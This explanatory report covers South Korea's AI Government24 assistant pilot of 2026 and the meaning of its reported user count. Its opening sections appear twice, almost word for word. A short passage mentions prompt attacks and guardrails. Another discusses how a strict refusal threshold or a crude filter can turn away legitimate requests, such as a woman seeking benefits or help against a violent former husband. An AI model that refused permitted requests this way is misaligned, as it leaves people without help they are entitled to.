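# South Korea's AI Government24 assistant and its pilot of March to June 2026

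## Finding a service on Government24 before 2026

On 9 March 2026 South Korea's Ministry of the Interior and Safety ("the ministry") opened a pilot of AI Government24, a generative AI assistant on the country's national portal for public services. The assistant lets people describe what they need in everyday words instead of official terms. At a briefing on 30 June, the ministry said the pilot had reached 28.48 million cumulative users after about three months (한, 2026, *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화*, ZDNet Korea).

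### The portal and its users

Government24 (정부24) is a website and phone app where people find public services, apply for them and receive certificates. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety runs it, though many of the services belong to other ministries, local governments and public institutions. According to the ministry's undated web page *Korea's Digital Government Exhibition Hall*, the ministry offers guidance on about 12,000 services, and people can apply for, track or obtain about 1,300 of them through Government24. For the rest, users presumably read a description of the service and then go to its provider.

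A government plan of April 2023 included a larger number, "over 1,500". Asia Business Daily reported at the time that this was how many scattered services the government hoped to link together by 2026, so it is a target, not a count of what Government24 offered.

The best evidence of how many Koreans use the portal is the official survey of e-government use, which the ministry runs every year with the National Information Society Agency. *2024년 전자정부서비스 이용실태조사 요약보고서*, by 행정안전부 (the ministry's Korean name), covers 4,000 people aged 16 to 74, who were asked in August and September 2024 about the previous twelve months. Of these, 92.0% had used an e-government service. Among those users, 89.5% had used the Government24 website and 85.4% the app, which put Government24 first on both lists, though only narrowly ahead of the tax portal Hometax among apps. That is about 82% of everyone in the age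 range for the website and 79% for the app. The survey leaves out people aged 75 and over, who probably need the most help with a website, so the share of all adults is likely to be somewhat lower.

Most of them come for paperwork. In the same survey, 76.7% of e-government users had gone online to view or obtain an official document, and 63.2% to apply for one. The Korean word for this is *minwon* (민원), translated here as "civil-affairs request", which means a formal request by a citizen to a public office. The survey's questionnaire lists certificates, permits and licences, registrations, notifications to the authorities, and inspections under this term.

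Requests for two documents in high demand will serve as examples throughout. The first is the resident registration abstract (주민등록등본), a certificate that shows who lives at an address according to the official register. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service in Collaboration* (2026) describes a typical case in which a man has to give a copy to a financial institution. Until March 2026, he would have had to go to the local community centre or log in to Government24 to get one. The second document is the land register (토지대장), the official record of a plot of land.

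### Knowing what to type

A man whose bank has told him the name of the document it wants can search for it fairly easily by typing that name into the Government24 search box.

A woman who has just moved house may not know the name of the service she needs. She has to file a *jeonip singo* (전입신고), a report of moving in, but the ordinary Korean word for moving house is *isa* (이사), which doesn't share a syllable with it. If she types "I moved house", as she would say it to a neighbour, a search box that looks for the names of services has nothing to match. At the June briefing, by 한's account, the ministry itself said that people found it hard to search or apply on Government24 without the exact name of a request or benefit.

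Benefits are harder to find, because a person may not know they exist. A 70-year-old who lives alone might qualify for a programme whose name translates roughly as "tailored care service for older people" (노인맞춤돌봄서비스), but she is unlikely to guess that name. Subsidy 24, the ministry's guide to benefits, covers about 10,000 and offers personalised recommendations for about 6,200, so people must find the other 3,800 or so themselves. The problem continued after the pilot. In late September 2026, 서울신문's *몰라서 못 받는 일 없도록…AI가 ‘복지 혜택’ 찾아준다* (2026), an article in the daily Seoul Shinmun, was still describing government efforts to reach people who miss benefits because they have never heard of them.

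The 2024 survey had no question about official names, so it is hard to tell how many people the naming problem stopped. In the closest question, people who had looked for a service online rated how easy it was to find the right website or app. Overall, 75.9% called it easy, 4.4% called it difficult, and the rest were neutral. Answers varied widely by age, with 91.1% of people in their thirties calling it easy, compared with 44.8% of those aged 60 to 74.

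Teenagers also had trouble. Only 76.9% of those aged 16 to 19 had used any e-government service, compared with 83.7% of people aged 60 to 74. Non-users aged 16 to 19 most often said their main reason was not knowing where to find the information or service they needed. Part of the explanation is probably that teenagers have little business with the state. Still, the pattern fits a portal that works well for people who already know the administrative vocabulary.

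Some evidence suggests that the difficulty of finding services was limited. In the same survey, 97.6% of e-government users said they were satisfied, though this figure excludes people who gave up before they became users. Many people also looked for services outside Government24. Among those aware of e-government services, 44.5% looked for them through private sites and apps such as Naver and Kakao, and 39.2% on Government24. Someone who typed "moved house what do I have to file" into Naver would very likely find a blog post with the official name, which they could then search for on Government24. This worked for people comfortable with search engines, but it didn't help those who weren't or those who didn't suspect that a benefit existed.

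### Search boxes, language models and agents

Some technical terms are necessary for what follows.

A keyword search compares the words a user types with the words in its list of services and returns the entries that share them. This is fast and predictable, and it is enough for a query like "resident registration abstract". It fails on "I moved house" because the relevant service is described in different words. Engineers can add lists of synonyms, but someone has to think of every phrase in advance.

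A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words are likely to follow which. It also learns which expressions are used in the same situations, so it can connect a remark about a new flat with the vocabulary of address registration without a programmer having specified that link. Generative AI is the broader term for systems that produce new text, images or sound in response to a request.

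The older government chatbot on Hometax answered only pre-set questions from fixed scripts, as the accounting firm Crowe explains in *AI-powered Hometax chatbot* (2026). Its generative replacement launched on 1 May 2026. In the 2024 survey, which counted even guide robots as AI, only 16.4% of respondents had used a government AI service, and just 5.0% of those aged 60 to 74. The survey also reports that 89.5% of dissatisfied users complained of not getting the answer they wanted. But only 2.5% of users were dissatisfied, or about sixteen people in the sample, so I would not rely on that figure.

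## Finding a service on Government24 before 2026

On 9 March 2026, South Korea's Ministry of the Interior and Safety began piloting AI Government24, a generative AI assistant on the national portal for public services. The assistant lets people describe what they need in everyday words instead of official terms. At a briefing on 30 June, the ministry said the pilot had reached 28.48 million cumulative users after about three months (한, 2026, *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화*, ZDNet Korea).

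### The portal and its users

Government24 (정부24) is a website and phone app where people find public services, apply for them and receive certificates. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety runs it, though many of the services belong to other ministries, local governments and public institutions. According to the ministry's undated web page *Korea's Digital Government Exhibition Hall*, the ministry offers guidance on about 12,000 services, and people can apply for, track or obtain about 1,300 of them through Government24. For the rest, users presumably read about the service and then go to whoever provides it.

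A government plan from April 2023 includes a larger number, "over 1,500", but this was a target and not a count of the services Government24 offered. Asia Business Daily reported at the time that the government hoped to link together that many scattered services by 2026.

The best evidence on how many Koreans use the portal is the official survey of e-government use, which the ministry (행정안전부) runs every year with the National Information Society Agency. In August and September 2024, they surveyed 4,000 people aged 16 to 74 about the previous twelve months (행정안전부, *2024년 전자정부서비스 이용실태조사 요약보고서*). Some 92.0% had used an e-government service. Of those users, 89.5% had used the Government24 website and 85.4% the app. Government24 ranked first among both websites and apps, though its app was only narrowly ahead of the one for the tax portal Hometax. These figures mean that about 82% of everyone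 in the age range used the website and 79% used the app. The share of all adults is likely to be somewhat lower, because the survey leaves out people aged 75 and over, who are probably the ones most in need of help with a website.

In the same survey, 76.7% of e-government users had gone online to view or obtain an official document, and 63.2% to apply for one. The Korean term for this kind of business is *minwon* (민원), or civil-affairs request, which means a citizen's formal request to a public office. The survey's questionnaire lists certificates, permits and licences, registrations, notifications to the authorities, and inspections under this term.

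The ministry's usual examples are two documents in high demand, the resident registration abstract (주민등록등본) and the land register (토지대장). The abstract shows who lives at an address according to the official register, and the land register is the official record of a plot of land. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service in Collaboration* (2026) describes a typical case in which a man has to give a financial institution a copy of the abstract. Until March 2026, getting one meant going to the local community centre or logging in to Government24.

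### Knowing what to type

The man whose bank wants a document can search for it fairly easily, because the bank has told him what the document is called and he can type that name into the search box.

People who have just moved house have to file a *jeonip singo* (전입신고), a report of moving in, but the ordinary Korean word for moving house is *isa* (이사), which shares no syllable with the official term. If they don't know that term and type "I moved house", a search box that looks for the names of services has nothing to match. By 한's account, the ministry itself said at the June briefing that people who didn't know the exact name of a request or benefit found it hard to search on Government24 and hard to apply.

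Benefits are even harder to find, because a person may not know they exist. A 70-year-old who lives alone might qualify for a programme whose name translates roughly as "tailored care service for older people" (노인맞춤돌봄서비스), but she is unlikely to guess that name. According to the Ministry of the Interior and Safety's exhibition page, Subsidy 24, the official guide to benefits, covers about 10,000 of them and offers personalised recommendations for about 6,200. People have to find the other 3,800 or so themselves. In late September 2026, after the pilot had ended, *몰라서 못 받는 일 없도록…AI가 ‘복지 혜택’ 찾아준다* (2026), an article in the daily Seoul Shinmun (서울신문), was still describing government efforts to reach people who miss benefits because they do not know about them.

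It is harder to establish how many people the naming problem stopped, because the 2024 survey had no question about official names. In the closest question, people who had looked for a service online rated how easy it was to find the right website or app. Overall, 75.9% called it easy and 4.4% called it difficult, but the answers varied widely by age. Among people in their thirties, 91.1% called it easy, compared with 44.8% of those aged 60 to 74.

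Teenagers had trouble as well. Only 76.9% of those aged 16 to 19 had used any e-government service, compared with 83.7% of those aged 60 to 74. The main reason teenage non-users gave most often was not knowing where to find the information or service they needed. Some of the gap is presumably because teenagers have little need to deal with the government, but the pattern also fits a portal that works well for people who already know the administrative vocabulary.

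The problem may have been less serious than it appears. In the same survey, 97.6% of e-government users said they were satisfied, though that figure excludes people who gave up before they became users. Much of the searching also took place outside Government24. Of the people who were aware of e-government services, 44.5% looked for them through private sites and apps such as Naver and Kakao, and 39.2% on Government24. Someone who asks Naver what to file after a move will very likely find the official name, which they can then look up on Government24. This is clumsy, and it works only for people who are at ease with a search engine and know that the benefit or service they need exists.

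### Search boxes, language models and agents

A keyword search compares the words a user types with those in its list of services and returns the entries that match. This is fast and predictable, and it is enough for a search like "resident registration abstract". It fails for "I moved house" because the list describes the same subject in different words. Engineers can add synonyms, but someone has to think of every phrase in advance.

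A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words are likely to follow which. In the process it also learns which expressions are used in the same situations, so it can connect a remark about a new flat with the vocabulary of address registration even though no programmer wrote that link. Generative AI is the broader term for systems that produce new text, images or sound on request.

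Older government chatbots did not compose their own answers. The one on Hometax answered only pre-set questions, from fixed scripts, according to Crowe's *AI-powered Hometax chatbot* (2026), a notice from an accounting firm. Its generative replacement launched on 1 May 2026. Few people had tried any government AI by 2024. In that year's survey, which counted even guide robots as AI, 16.4% of respondents had used such a service, but only 5.0% of those aged 60 to 74 had. Only 2.5% of users, or about sixteen people in the whole sample, found these services inconvenient, and 89.5% of that group complained of not getting the answer they wanted.

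A model that writes likely-sounding sentences will sometimes produce a false one, worded as confidently as the true ones. This is called hallucination. It does little harm in a chat about films, but someone who acts on an invented benefit or a wrong list of required papers can lose an afternoon at the community centre. The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches relevant entries from a trusted database and the model answers from those. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Shin & Kim's *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a legal assistant for Korean civil servants that uses the technique. Even so, officials treat its answers as material for review, not as a final legal judgment.

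An AI agent carries out a task for the user instead of only giving information about it. For the resident registration abstract, an assistant explains where to apply and opens the right page, whereas an agent files the request and returns the document. In the newspaper Electronic Times, 최 (2026), *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입*, makes the same distinction between the pilot, which guided people and told them how to apply, and the agent that the ministry plans, which would handle the request itself.

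### From platform government to AI government

On 14 April 2023, under President Yoon Suk-yeol, the Presidential Commission on the Digital Platform Government presented a plan to build, by 2026, a single portal where people could use every public service with one ID. Citizens would no longer need to remember to go to Hometax for national taxes, a second site for local taxes and a third for welfare applications. According to Asia Business Daily, the plan also included an AI-powered "Benefit Notifier" that would draw on 1,021 central ministry welfare services to alert people to benefits suited to their circumstances.

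Both measures bypass the search box. With the single portal, people don't need to know where a service is, and with the Notifier, they don't need to know that it exists. But neither lets someone who has moved house say so and get an answer. The commission wanted a large AI model for the government's exclusive use, but it intended to train the model on internal documents and press releases, and it listed the project under the work of officials rather than services to the public.

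The ministry's emphasis changed between its yearly plans for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 plan (행정안전부, 2024) made "digital platform government" one of five fields and listed a breakdown of the administrative computer network among the previous year's problems. The 2025 plan (행정안전부, 2025) called the field "digital government", made it one of three, and listed the demand for innovation with fast-changing AI among the remaining tasks.

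Under President Lee Jae-myung, the title came to include AI. His government's list of 123 national tasks, dated September 2025, includes five on AI, numbered 20 to 24. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, by the Korea University professor 김 (2026), reports that four of them went to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Task 24, to build the world's best "AI democratic government", went to the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. The strategy that the ministry brought to the Cabinet on 25 August 2026 goes beyond services and includes an AI platform where citizens propose and debate policy, according to *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화* (최, 2026).

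A draft rule of November 2025, 행정안전부 (2025), turns the ministry's Digital Government Innovation Office into an AI Government Office with three bureaus, for policy, services and infrastructure. A division in the services bureau takes charge of the unified online window for civil-affairs requests and the systems that notify people of benefits. It is unclear how much this changed besides the names. The first duty of the new policy division is still "e-government policy", and none of the 18 additional posts listed in the draft's summary are in the AI office. 강 (2026) reported in *“행정 전면 AI로 재설계”…'AI 민주정부' 속도* that the office's head, Hwang Gyu-cheol, called the move beyond digital transformation to AI transformation a new paradigm for government innovation at a forum in Seoul in September 2026.

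By early 2026 the assistant was part of the government's AI planning. The national AI action plan of February, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), makes public-sector adoption of AI one of twelve strategic fields. Under task 24, the government also chose 30 core projects where it expected AI to make a large difference soon, as a first step towards using AI across all its policy functions by 2030. *AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로* (최, 2026) lists AI Government24 first among the examples, together with the AI National Secretary, a government assistant inside the Naver and KakaoTalk apps.

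Much of the preparation concerned data. A model can recommend a service such as the move-in report only if it has a usable description of it, and hundreds of separate bodies held these descriptions. Digital Today reported that the ministry began linking the services of 325 organisations and standardising their data for use by language models, and that a full launch was due in the fourth quarter, after the pilot.

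## The March 2026 launch and how the assistant answers

On 8 March 2026, the day before the pilot opened, the ministry announced the assistant as part of a larger overhaul of Government24+ (정부24+), the rebuilt version of Government24 that had gone online the previous July. According to a News1 agency report, summarised in a policy news digest by the Korea Insurance Development Institute (KIDI), people could ask what they had to do after moving house or what support they could get for a new baby. The AI would analyse the meaning of the question and list the services and procedures that applied. If a question was vague, the assistant would ask a follow-up question to narrow it down.

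### What opened in March

Several other changes had little to do with language models. People could now use fifty services run by other bodies inside Government24+, such as filing complaints to the national petition site and looking up personal customs codes. Another 513, including the Supreme Court's family relations certificate, opened without a second login. People could reorder a document they had requested before with one click, and the phone app cut steps from awkward applications such as the land register. The ministry also added a simplified screen for older people and a "life journey guide", which groups requests and benefits by events such as a birth, a wedding or a move.

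Someone who had just moved house could presumably open that guide, look under moving and find the move-in report without asking an AI. So if people found services more easily after March, the guide and the shorter forms may be part of the reason.

It is less clear whether people had to log in to use the assistant. KIDI's summary mentions login only in connection with the 513 linked services. But 한 reported from the June briefing that the ministry had broken down the pilot's queries by age group, so the ministry must have known or estimated the ages of at least some users. This could mean that everyone had to log in, or that the assistant was open to everyone and some users happened to be logged in.

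The assistant could not yet issue documents. The ministry said from the start that issuing documents through conversation would come later, and *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화* (김, 2026) gives December as the starting date.

### Was it the ordinary search box?

Minister Yoon Ho-jung said at the launch that the era of using government services through conversation instead of search had begun. However, *AI 민원부터 AI 순찰차·재해복구까지…미래 행정기술 총출동* (남, 2026) reports that by late June the portal showed the AI's results together with the old keyword results, and that people could go straight from a result to the service. 남 describes this as an improvement, so the layout in March may have been different. In late June the ministry also showed the service at a public-sector AI fair in Goyang, near Seoul, using the example of a person who types "I lost my passport" without knowing to ask for a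 "passport reissue".

The ministry's figures also suggest that the assistant handled ordinary searches. According to 한, 93% of the pilot's queries were keyword queries, which contained little more than the name of a service or document. One would expect a share that high if the AI sat behind the portal's usual search box or answered alongside it, although people do sometimes type bare keywords into a chat window out of habit. DigitalToday reports that "intelligent search" is one of the two functions the ministry put at the centre of AI Government24.

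If that is right, someone who typed "resident registration abstract" into Government24 in April, as they had the year before, became a user of a generative AI assistant, possibly without noticing. That would greatly change how to interpret the ministry's user count. The evidence is indirect, but a description of the March screen would settle the question.

### The model, the contractor and the cost

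한's account of the briefing, KIDI's summary of the launch and DigitalToday's article on the ministry's plans all omit the model's name, the company that built the system, where it runs and the price. A contract may well be on public record, but the press coverage of the assistant does not point to one.

A week after AI Government24 opened, the ministry began piloting a service that lets local officials ask questions about public finance in everyday language. KIDI's digest puts its cost at about 1.1 billion won and names the Korea Local Information Research and Development Institute as the ministry's partner. A nationwide system such as AI Government24 would presumably cost a good deal more, since it has to handle many more users and subjects.

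The closest comparison for AI Government24's model is the legal assistant for civil servants, which the government built in about a month. Shin & Kim report that the legal assistant uses Korean-built foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs) on an AI platform shared across government. Naver and a smaller company, 42Maru, are helping to build such a platform, according to 남. AI Government24 may use the same platform, but this is a guess. Civil servants reach the legal assistant through an internal administrative network, and a service for the public needs a different means of access.

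The portal underneath the assistant is "cloud-native", according to Asia Business Daily's *Key Functions No Longer Require Separate Authentication... Government24+ Launches on the 10th*. The term describes software built to run on cloud computers, where engineers can add capacity when traffic rises. It doesn't specify whose cloud the portal uses, and the language model could run elsewhere.

These gaps matter in practice. If a private company runs the model, every question leaves the ministry's systems to be answered, so what the ministry removes from it beforehand is important.

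### From "I moved house" to the move-in report

The ministry has described only parts of the answering process. At the June briefing, according to 한, it said that the system masks personal data on entry, considers a question's context, relies on data about statutory civil-affairs requests and public services, gives no answer when the match is weak, connects people to the application, and destroys personal data when the conversation ends. It did not explain how these parts fit together, so the order of the middle steps below and nearly all of the mechanics are inferred from how engineers usually build such systems.

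Take the woman who types "I moved house" (나 이사했어), which is the ministry's own example.

**Masking** hides identifying details, ideally before they reach the model or any log. Her sentence should pass through unchanged because it contains none. Other people type more than they need to, and someone who adds their name, resident registration number and new address has disclosed most of what a fraudster would want.

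The filter has to be selective, however. The ministry's examples from the pilot include a 70-year-old living alone who asked about benefits, and a series of questions about support for pregnancy and infertility treatment. The assistant needs private details such as age, household and health to answer questions like these. The filter therefore presumably removes identifying information but keeps details of the user's circumstances. An address can identify a household, but it also determines which local government's benefits apply. If the filter removes it, the user gets a more general answer.

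When a user types "I moved house" without asking a question, the model has to infer that she probably wants to know what she has to file. It also has to handle misspellings. The 70-year-old mistyped the Korean word for "benefit", and the assistant still recommended the tailored care service and job support for older people. A simple keyword search would have found nothing for the misspelt word.

The assistant also used earlier turns of a conversation, so follow-up questions about pregnancy and infertility did not have to repeat everything. This lets people approach a service gradually, but mistakes can also carry over. If the assistant wrongly infers in the first turn that the woman rents her flat, it may keep offering her help for tenants until she notices and corrects the error.

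When a request is vague, the assistant asks a further question, which protects against a confident answer to the wrong problem but adds another exchange. "I moved house" might well be vague enough to prompt such a question, since a move can also involve a car, a school or a business, but the ministry presents it as a request that leads to recommendations.

**Matching.** The system then has to connect her sentence to an entry in the government's data. The usual method turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The computer scores how close the question's list *q* is to the list *d* for each service, often with the formula

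similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line cancels out the effect of their lengths, so the score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In an invented example, "I moved house" scores 0.81 against the move-in report and 0.58 against a licence for removal firms. The ministry mentioned only a "match rate", which its system may calculate differently.

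The system can recommend only services in the official records it matches against, which prevents one kind of hallucination, invented services. This method is close to the retrieval-augmented generation that the legal assistant uses, although that term does not appear in 한's account of the briefing.

The drawback is that the answers can be only as good as the records. If a city changes which documents it requires and nobody updates the entry, the assistant will find the right entry but give the old list. The model may also introduce errors when it rewrites a correct entry in friendlier language. The ministry evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved, because it said in June that it would strengthen the guardrails and standardise data across ministries to minimise hallucination.

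The assistant does not answer when the match is weak. Somebody has to choose the threshold for a weak match, and it is probably the most important setting in the system.

Suppose 100 people ask questions, and the closest entry in the data is right for 85 of them and wrong for 15. With a lenient threshold, the system might answer 83 people correctly and 11 wrongly, and refuse 6. With a strict one, it might answer 66 correctly and 3 wrongly, and refuse 31. The strict threshold prevents 8 wrong answers, but 17 fewer people get a correct one. These numbers are made up, but real systems involve the same trade-off, and only a better model or better data can produce more correct answers and fewer wrong ones at once.

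The better setting depends on who is asking. A man who wants the land register loses little if the assistant refuses to answer, because the keyword results will show it anyway. A woman looking for a benefit she cannot name gets no help from the keyword results, and she may take the lack of an answer to mean that she isn't entitled to anything. Caution therefore does the most harm to the people the ministry built the assistant to help. 한's article gives neither the threshold nor the share of questions that the assistant refused, so it is unclear how cautious the ministry made the assistant.

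"I moved house" should be a strong match for the move-in report, so the assistant recommends that report and links to the application. According to DigitalToday, the assistant is also designed to explain the procedure and the documents required. The woman then has to complete the form herself.

This division of labour is a safeguard, whether or not the ministry intended it as one. If the assistant picks the wrong service, the user sees an irrelevant page and goes back, and her official record is unchanged. The drawback is that the assistant helps with only part of the job, so someone who struggles with online forms will still struggle with this one.

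The ministry said the system destroys personal and sensitive information as soon as the conversation ends. This limits what an intruder could steal and what an official could look up out of curiosity.

The ministry must have kept the text of at least some queries, presumably without names or numbers attached, because it sorted the pilot's queries into keywords and sentences and quoted the 70-year-old's question with its spelling mistake. Keeping the text is reasonable, since improving the system requires knowing what people asked it. But it makes good masking more important, because any personal detail that the filter misses could stay in the stored text.

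Deletion can also make the assistant's mistakes harder to prove. If the assistant gives a man the wrong deadline and he loses a benefit, the office may have no record of what it told him when he complains, and he would need a screenshot as evidence.

All of these checks take time as well, and some users left before the answer came.

### Abuse and guardrails

The ministry told the June briefing that some users had sent the assistant abusive language, illegal requests and prompt attacks, which are attempts to manipulate a model through the wording of a request. 한's account gives no figures, so there may have been anywhere from a handful of cases to many thousands among the more than 30 million queries.

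In response, the ministry applied guardrails that block improper questions. Such a guardrail is usually a second, smaller model or a set of rules that checks each request before the main model answers, and often checks the answer too. Rejecting weak matches probably also helps, because a request unrelated to public services should not match any of them.

An insult or criminal advice from the assistant could embarrass the government, since it would carry the ministry's name and a screenshot would spread quickly. The danger to other people's records was probably smaller during the pilot, because the assistant could recommend and link but could not issue or change anything. Someone might have manipulated it into writing something foolish, but would still have had to get past the portal's login to obtain another person's documents. An assistant that issues documents needs stronger protection,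 and the ministry plans to strengthen its defences against prompt attacks as it introduces that service.

Guardrails also block legitimate requests. A woman might write that her former husband has threatened to kill her and ask how to keep him from finding her new address. Her request is proper, but a crude filter would block it because of its wording, and she is among the people a refusal could harm most. A good guardrail has to take account of a message's purpose as well as its words. The ministry has published no error rate that would show how well this one does that.

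### The AI National Secretary

On the day the pilot opened, the ministry also held a ceremony for the AI National Secretary in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The AI National Secretary is the assistant inside the Naver search and KakaoTalk messaging apps. Lee, in *naver kakao launch ai citizen secretary with interior ministry*, gives its launch date as 10 March, a day after the ceremony.

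This service could already issue documents, which AI Government24 could not. Someone whose bank wanted a resident registration abstract could request it in either app, prove their identity once and receive it. According to Lee, Naver's version could also send the document directly to the bank if the bank was a registered recipient. Both versions offered about 100 types of electronic certificate and let people search for and book around 1,200 public sports facilities and meeting rooms.

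The two companies built their versions separately. Naver used its own language model, HyperCLOVA X, and put the service behind a button in the "My" tab of its app. Its version also explained, with sources, how certificates differ and what they cost. Kakao used its own model, Kanana, and people reached the service by adding an official channel to their KakaoTalk contacts. Kakao (2026) says a separate model, Kanana Safeguard, filters harmful content. The public does not know which model answers on the government's own portal.

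The early version was probably less complete than the publicity suggested. Kakao promised at launch that people could go from search to booking in one step. Asia Business Daily's *Just Say 'Issue My Certificate'* reports that on 14 May the company announced an update that let users complete bookings within KakaoTalk, which implies that they previously had to finish elsewhere. The update also added a voice function. By August, Seoul Shinmun (서울신문) was reporting praise from users who found it easier to get the papers for a *jeonse* loan, which covers the large deposit that many Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent. These are individual reactions, and such an article is less likely to include people who gave up on the service.

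Two private apps could issue documents nine months before the government's own assistant, most likely because they had a much narrower job. A request for one of about 100 certificates is fairly easy to recognise, and Naver's version could pass it to an electronic certificate system that the ministry already ran. AI Government24 had to handle requests for almost anything a person might want from the state. The ministry started with the hard part, which was finding the right service.

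The two pilots therefore suited different people. At launch, the AI National Secretary on Naver and Kakao offered certificates and bookings, which suited the man with the bank. Its guidance for events such as a move was still only a goal, so the woman who typed "I moved house" was better off with AI Government24, although neither pilot could take her from that sentence to a completed move-in report. According to 박 (2026), in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*, the government plans to combine the services in 2027 under the name AI National Secretary.

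The private apps also differ from AI Government24 on privacy. In them, a request for an official document begins inside a product that also earns money from what people search for and buy. Naver's version, for instance, follows a booking with recommendations for nearby restaurants. Asia Business Daily's *Just Say "Issue My Certificate" on Naver or Kakao App* (2026) reports close consultation with the National Intelligence Service on security for the AI National Secretary. That should help against intruders, but it does not determine how long a company keeps the conversation or what else it may use it for. The ministry promised to delete AI Government24 conversations. Kakao's announcement describes the filter for harmful content but contains no such promise.

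## What the figure of 28.48 million users counts

On 30 June 2026 Hwang Gyu-cheol, head of the ministry's AI Government Office, presented the pilot's results at the government complex in Sejong. The results covered about three months from 9 March. 한 reports that AI Government24 recorded 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million cumulative queries in that time, and that Hwang called it the government AI service Koreans use most. 최 gives the same totals in Electronic Times and adds that the ministry described the pilot as a model for bringing AI into the public sector.

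Neither reporter explains what "cumulative users" means. In the Korean phrase, *nujeok iyongja* (누적 이용자), *nujeok* means only that a total has built up over time. A person who returns on another day may or may not be counted again. So the figure could mean that 28.48 million people tried the assistant, or that far fewer people used it 28.48 million times in total.

The Korean wording is weak evidence that the figure counts distinct people. Both articles use *myeong* (명), the word for counting people, for the users and *geon* (건), the word for counting cases, for the queries. However, Korean cinemas also use *myeong* for a film's cumulative audience, which is the number of tickets sold, so someone who sees the same film three times is counted three times.

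### The arithmetic

Dividing the queries by the users gives

30.46 million ÷ 28.48 million ≈ 1.07 queries per counted user.

There were 1.98 million more queries than users. If everyone in the count asked at least one question, then at most 1.98 million people asked a second, and at least 26.5 million asked exactly one. More people could have asked a second question if the ministry also counted those who opened the assistant and typed nothing. If half of the counted users typed nothing, for example, the other half averaged about 2.1 questions each.

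The total averages about 316,000 users a day over 90 days. But "about three months" is vague, and if the ministry kept counting until the day of the briefing, the average was about 250,000 a day over 114 days.

*South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) puts the population at 52 million. If each of the 28.48 million users was a different person, they would make up about 55% of that population. The share would be higher among people who could plausibly use a government website, because the 52 million includes babies and people who never go online.

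The figure of 28.48 million users is high but not impossible. In the 2024 survey of e-government use, about 82% of people aged 16 to 74 had used the Government24 website within a year. If that rate held for the whole population, which is a generous assumption, the portal would have about 43 million users a year. Two thirds of them would have had to use the assistant within three months.

### People or visits

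The number of "users" one person adds to the total depends on the method of counting. Suppose the woman who has just moved house types "I moved house" on a Monday morning in March and comes back that evening to look for the resident registration abstract. The following week she searches for the abstract again because her bank wants a newer copy, and in May she looks up the land register. She is one person who has made four visits, on three days in two months, and asked one question each time.

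| Method of counting | Users she adds | Queries per counted user |
|---|---|---|
| Different people over the whole pilot | 1 | 4 |
| Different people each month, added together | 2 | 2 |
| Different people each day, added together | 3 | 1.3 |
| Visits | 4 | 1 |

Website operators use all of these methods, and the result of any of them can be called a cumulative total. The ratio of queries to users gets closer to 1 as the unit used to count users gets finer. The ministry's ratio of 1.07 is about what one would expect from a count of visits if most people searched once and left.

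If the users counted were all different people, the same ratio would mean that more than nine in ten of them asked only one question in three months. None of those people would have retried a failed search, answered a follow-up question from the assistant or come back for a second document. That is hard to believe of nearly everyone, particularly when the ministry's own examples from the pilot include a series of questions about pregnancy and infertility treatment. Some people surely did ask only once, since a person may need the land register once in ten years.

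If the figure counts distinct people, an average of 316,000 first-time users would also have had to arrive each day, including in the last weeks, when close to half the country would already have tried the assistant. A count of visits could reach the same daily average with many repeat users.

The assistant's privacy design also suggests that the figure counts conversations rather than distinct people. The system deletes personal information after each conversation, so it can't recognise the woman when she returns in May unless the portal keeps a separate record of logins or browsers. The portal may well keep one, because the ministry was able to break down the queries by age group, but conversations are still the easiest thing for such a system to count. Even a count of browsers would include her twice if she used both her phone and a laptop.

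한 gives the 93% for keyword searches as a share of queries, while 최 gives it as a share of users. One of them may have worded it loosely. The difference matters little in practice because the ratio of queries to users is so close to 1, but such a ratio is odd if the users were different people over three months.

### Two countries that publish people separately

gov.gr's *New services* (2025), a page of statistics from Greece's national portal for public services, reports two totals for the period from the portal's launch to June 2025. In that time 8,743,588 different citizens had obtained at least one document or filed at least one electronic declaration. They had done so in 357,964,647 visits, which is about 41 visits per person.

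Greece has about ten million people, so 358 million cannot be a count of citizens. South Korea's figure is less clear because 28.48 million is smaller than the country's population and could be a count of people. If the Greek government had published only its visits for the first few weeks, readers would have had the same difficulty telling whether the figure counted people or visits.

The Greek figures also help to test whether 316,000 a day is a believable number of visits. The Greek portal opened in March 2020, and its total averages roughly 186,000 completed visits a day in a country with about a fifth of South Korea's population. At the same rate per head, Government24 would have more than 900,000 a day. The Korean figure is therefore modest for a count of visits, even though the Greek one excludes people who left without a document. The comparison is rough because the two portals offer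 different services and the Greek average covers more than five years.

gov.gr advertises "2.300.000+ chats" for its own digital assistant, which is still in a test version. This label is much clearer than "users", because a chat is an event and one person can have many.

Ukraine published counts of both users and messages for the AI assistant on the web portal of Diia, its government services platform. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* cites a June 2026 ministry update, according to which the assistant had received 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people since autumn 2025, or a little under six messages each. According to Apolitical, nearly 23 million people had used the wider Diia platform, so the assistant had reached about 1.5% of them.

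Part of the gap between nearly six and 1.07 comes from differences between the products. A chat message can be as short as "yes" or "the second one", whereas most queries to the Korean assistant were names of services, which need no reply. The Ukrainian count also covers a longer period. Still, if both governments were counting people, these differences would have to explain a more than fivefold gap.

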